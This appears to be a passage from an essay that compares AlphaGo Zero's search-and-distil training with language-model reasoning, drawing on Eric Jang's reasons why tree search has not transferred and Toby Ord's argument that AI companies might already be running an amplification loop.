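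Most of these differences suggest that results from Go are too optimistic, but some open-ended questions may be easier to distil than Go. One extra stone can change the best move in Go, while a practical question may have many adequate answers. Language models have also learned to do without some slow procedures, such as rephrasing a question first. If much of deliberation consists of such procedures, a distilled model might keep more of the benefit of deliberation than a Go network keeps of the benefit of search. The 2,130-point gap in Go is therefore not an estimate of the gap for amplified human deliberation, or even a reliable lower limit.

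### Why tree search has not transferred to language models

Researchers could test the analogy much more directly if MCTS worked as well in language models as in Go. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Eric Jang gave several reasons why it doesn't yet, including that a partial solution is harder to evaluate than a Go position and can continue in an almost unlimited number of ways.

Jang also points out that a language model would almost never sample the same step of reasoning twice, so the visit counts that guide a search in Go would be of very little use. If 16 simulations each try a different next sentence, every sentence gets one sixteenth of the visits. A model trained on these shares would learn nothing about which sentence was best, whereas in Go the better moves collect more visits. The model could be trained on the estimated values instead, but each value would come from a single evaluation,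 and the result would depend heavily on the value network's accuracy.

Jang also worries that such a search would be too greedy and might choose steps that are obviously correct but don't help solve the problem. He thinks some kind of forward search could still succeed, perhaps in mathematics, where a solver can return to an earlier step and compare different paths. A business negotiation has less of this structure. Dwarkesh Patel suggested that language models may already have learned to do a form of search in their written reasoning.

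Language models get less precise guidance when learning to reason than AlphaGo Zero gets when learning to play. AlphaGo Zero's search provides an improved target for every move. Reinforcement learning for a language model often rewards a whole chain of thought if the final answer is right, which strengthens both useful and useless steps.

A better teacher doesn't have to be a tree search. For games such as StarCraft, Jang described training a separate policy to beat one fixed opponent, then training the main policy on that specialist's moves. But training the specialist still requires knowing who won each game, so the method doesn't solve the problem for questions that nobody can grade.

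The difficulties with MCTS mean that success in Go is not direct evidence for the amplification step that Christiano proposes. But they don't rule out iterated amplification, which divides questions into parts and doesn't need visit counts.

### Could AI companies already be running this loop?

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that AI companies might use a similar loop to train language models. A company could start with a model such as GPT-4o and make it reason at length, as OpenAI's o1 does. It would then train a new model to give equally good answers without the long reasoning, and repeat the process with that model. Ord calculates that AlphaGo Zero's longer training run went through about 1,160 rounds of 25,000 games each.

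If this worked for language models, it could speed up progress considerably, because each round might take much less time than the gap between major pretraining runs. But Ord warns that the gains might soon level off, that each round might require a larger model, or that the method might need years of engineering. It could also work only in mathematics and programming.

Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on the output of many runs of o1. According to another report, xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining when it developed Grok 4. If these reports are accurate, companies are using large amounts of inference to improve later models, but that doesn't establish that they are distilling the benefit of long reasoning into direct answers. A model trained on o1's output may instead learn to reason better at similar or greater length. Ord notes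 that o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the smallest model in OpenAI's o1 series.

Clear evidence of the loop would be a series of models in which each new one performed as well when answering immediately as the previous one did after long reasoning. In October 2025, Ord wrote that nobody had yet seen a company succeed with this method for language models. Models have become better at solving mathematics problems without written reasoning. The loop would cause such an improvement, but so could larger models and better training data.

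The lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that no company has tried, because, as Ord points out, a company could improve a model this way without telling anyone outside. The EU AI Act would count the compute used, but its oversight requirements apply only once the company puts the model on the European market.

Even a successful loop of this kind would test only part of Christiano's proposal. Companies would probably start with mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many of the answers, much as the rules of a board game determine who won. Success there would show that long reasoning can be distilled repeatedly when the results are easy to verify, but not that the method preserves alignment or works for questions whose answers nobody can check.
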